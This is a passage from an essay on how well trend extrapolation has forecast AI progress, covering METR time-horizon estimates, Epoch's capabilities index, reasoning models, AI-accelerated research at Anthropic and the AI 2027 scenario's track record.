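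These forecasts can now be roughly checked. METR estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a time horizon of one hour. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about 18 months later. A seven-month doubling time predicts a horizon of 6 hours by then, and a four-month one predicts 23. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in The Information, Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours. Both forecasts were too low, but the faster one was off by less than a factor of two. The slower one predicted a 40-hour horizon in the spring of 2028.

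The trend was a useful guide if the forecaster chose the right part of it. In early 2025, she had six years of data that suggested a doubling time of seven months, and about one year of data that suggested a shorter one. Statisticians usually prefer the longer record, but in this case it would have misled her.

### Running out of tasks

The check above compares two sets of tasks because METR has had to keep adding harder ones. In January 2026, METR expanded the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons (METR, 2026). The doubling time over the whole record stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days when measured from 2023 and 89 days when measured from 2024.

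Some of that speed came from the new tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time was 165 days measured from 2023 and 109 days measured from 2024. When METR changed the suite, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. Of the 31 tasks expected to take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only 5 and had estimated the times for the rest. It put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

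If a model completes nearly every task in a test, the results give little evidence of the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. METR publishes its latest estimates of this length in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In May 2026, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The best model had already reached that limit.

*How to game the METR plot* objects instead that the original suite had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered for the newest models, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a horizon considerably. Many of these tasks were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning jobs, which AI companies train their models to do. The companies have commercial reasons for this and needn't be trying to influence METR's chart, but the horizon may still overstate how well their models do other kinds of work.

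METR published its next revision on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on work related to AI research. The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Time horizons were still growing exponentially, and Faisal gives the doubling time as 3.6 months.

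### One score from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale. It can place a weak model and a strong one on that scale even when no single test is useful for comparing them, because both can share tests with the models in between.

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index had risen about 15 points a year since April 2024. That was about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Epoch more recently estimated a rate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

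In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the energy and technology writer Naam mentions a rule of thumb that a gain of about five points on the index corresponds to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, horizons would double every 4.3 months, close to METR's recent figures. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both groups test the same models, partly on the same kinds of problem.

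A forecaster who extended Epoch's line in April 2024 would have been 14 points too low after two years. By the same rule of thumb, her horizon forecast would have been too short by a factor of seven.

### Reasoning models

The invention of reasoning models may explain much of the change in slope. OpenAI released the first widely available one, o1-preview, in September 2024. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of steps before it answers. It is trained with a form of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the final answer, and chains that led to correct answers become more likely. This works best in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

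At least one person described the goal publicly beforehand. Noam Brown had built programs that beat professional poker players, partly by letting them search through possible moves before acting. When he joined OpenAI in July 2023, he wrote that he wanted to find a general version of this method for language models. He thought the answers might be a thousand times slower and more expensive, but that people would gladly accept that for a new cancer drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

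Brown had a functional description and some idea of the design, much like Szilard with his missing element. He didn't claim to know how to do it or when it would work. Outsiders who read his post could have forecast that OpenAI would try, but they had little evidence for judging whether it would succeed.

Other people forecast the capability without specifying a method. In late 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, recorded their probabilities that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky said more than 16% and Christiano less than 8%. AI did reach that level by 2025, which both had thought unlikely, and the result favours Yudkowsky by only about two to one. But they could disagree and later compare forecasts without first having to invent the reasoning model.

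What happened to the trend is less clear. Kwa and colleagues found that o3, a reasoning model, was further above the long-run line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). By METR's revised figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023. If horizons had doubled every seven months from then on, the best model of November 2025 would have had a horizon of about 83 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes that month, roughly four times as long and 13 months ahead of the predicted date.

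The old trend therefore did not fully account for the invention's effect. It was still far better than no forecast, since horizons had grown about ninetyfold and the trend was off by a factor of four. However, METR published the trend in 2025, after reasoning models had appeared, so nobody made this forecast in 2023.

It is also uncertain how much of the change reasoning models caused. Epoch dates its break to April 2024, five months before o1-preview was released, though a break is hard to date exactly from a few dozen models. Some forecasters expected progress to slow again once companies were using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning. METR's November figures don't show a slowdown yet.

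### Open problems as a test

Most benchmarks use questions whose answers somebody already knows. A model that solves an open mathematical problem has made a discovery, so forecasts about open problems test more directly whether discoveries can be predicted.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath project has a set of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model gets a fixed budget, and Epoch counts how many it solves. A model that solved 5 of the 68, or about 7%, would probably solve about five of another 68 problems of the same kind on the same budget. The sample is small, so its true success rate could reasonably be anywhere from 3% to 16%.

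Nobody could use the 7% figure to predict which five problems the model would solve, or how. It would also be a poor guide to how well a model with ten times the budget would do, or to whether a model could solve a famous conjecture that hundreds of mathematicians have already worked on. Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and some are probably open only because few people have tried them.

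Some problems listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, when it had actually found published solutions that the keeper of the best-known list of these problems didn't know about. Finding them was useful, but it is weak evidence of how soon a model will prove something new.

Even a low success rate by an AI model could make the older statistics on waiting times unreliable. At Hisano and Sornette's constant 1% chance per year, mathematicians would need about seven years to settle 7% of a set of conjectures. If a model settled that many in a week, the 1% rate would no longer be useful for forecasting similar problems.

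In late November 2026, the blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The first version of the proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. A computer check leaves little doubt about the steps, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis. If the proof holds up, it will be a discovery whose date could not have been predicted from success rates on easier problems.

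### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

All these projections assume that the slope stays the same. It might not, because AI companies now use their own models to do research. If better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, the line will bend upwards.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. They looked at Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gives the rates as about 15 points a year before and 29 after.

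At five points per doubling, a gain of 15 points a year means the time horizon doubles every four months, and a gain of 29 means it doubles about every two months. In two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to 64 hours at the first rate and to about 3,100 hours at the second. This assumes that Anthropic's index behaves like Epoch's and that the five-point rule of thumb still works so far beyond the data.

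METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current 1.9-fold speed-up, which implies that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said that the overall acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times and that growth before October 2025 might have been unusually slow. 凤凰网 reports that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were.

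The shape of the curve is also open to dispute. The public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with no lasting change in the rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes this but thinks the unreleased models rule out a single jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fitted well. Forecasters would want to know whether the slope changed, because a steeper slope would keep affecting progress after the jump.

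Outsiders can't tell from the published report how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report "is missing too much". Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

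Naam thinks the benchmarks are the problem. He used data OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI to estimate that models completed 80% of real research tasks only if the tasks were about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The lengths he derived from the index and METR's trend were 33 and 41 times longer. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

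Naam's evidence about the level of the time horizon is strong. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on this work was far shorter than a week. Part of the gap arises because METR timed people who were new to the code, but that was supposed to make a roughly tenfold difference, and Naam's ratios are larger.

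The evidence about growth is more mixed. Naam calculates that from June to October OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend. But since March the agents' success rate had doubled from 23% on two-to-four-hour tasks and risen from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. They now succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so their horizon at that success rate had more than doubled. OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. If they handed over harder ones as the models improved, these figures understate the progress.

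The same staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind OpenAI's latest models, although one researcher said an agent had suggested important ones. This is consistent with AI speeding up programming and testing while people still choose what to try. If so, research could get faster for a while, then slow down again when ideas became the bottleneck. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and had little confidence in its conclusion.

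### How AI 2027 has scored

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, is a good test of trend forecasting because it assumed that the trend would accelerate. It gave dates and numbers, so readers could start checking its forecasts almost immediately.

Early progress was slower than the scenario predicted. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the scenario predicted models would score 85% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. Models had scored about 64% in April and had since reached 75%, a gain of 11 points out of the expected 21. In early 2026, the authors graded all their measurable predictions for 2025 by comparing how much each quantity had changed with how much they had expected it to change. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

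Another commenter in tdo's thread compared the scenario's curve for the 80% time horizon with GPT-5, released in August 2025. The curve reached four hours at the end of that year, but GPT-5's horizon was only 25 minutes. The commenter took this as strong evidence against the curve and thought it implausible that a model with eight times GPT-5's horizon would arrive that year. None did, but Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, so the curve was only a few months early.

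By November 2026, AI progress seemed to be ahead of the original scenario on one measure, how much AI was speeding up research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that, if METR was right about Anthropic, the speedup had reached a level that the scenario had predicted for five months later. On the length of real research tasks, however, Naam estimates that the scenario was too optimistic by a factor of more than 100. Lifland and colleagues had warned that real tasks might lag behind benchmark tasks, though perhaps not by so much.

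These grades can all be correct, since they measure different things. Whether AI 2027 is "on track" depends on which of its predictions the reader cares about.

The METR report had a large effect on the forecasts of a group that includes Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo. They predict when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. Lifland moved his median date from about 2030 to 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given such an acceleration only about a 4% chance, and puts his own probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. A three-year shift after one heavily redacted report suggests that these forecasts depend heavily on the slope of the capability trend, the part outsiders can check least.

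### Which score would count as AGI

Even a forecaster who trusts the trend completely has to specify which score she is waiting for. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead named this as a weakness of their group's earlier model. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew which time horizon would let a company replace its programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

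They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They take the speed-up, subtract one, and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast today, the remainder is 0.5. If that doubles every six months, it will be 2 in a year, and programmers will work three times as fast. This measures something closer to what the group wants to predict, but somebody still has to choose the speed-up at which people are no longer needed.

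The exact threshold may matter less than it seems. Suppose one person thinks AGI needs a horizon of a working month and another thinks it needs a working year, which is 12 times as long. If the horizon doubles every four months, AI reaches the second threshold only 14 months after the first. If it doubles every seven months, the gap is 25 months.

Forecasting from the horizon works only if the missing abilities improve along with it. Tests on software don't cover physical work, and they may not measure judgment either. In METR's November update, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and that METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. One result can't establish a trend, so forecasters will need several more rounds of such tests before they can say how fast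 models are improving at this kind of work.
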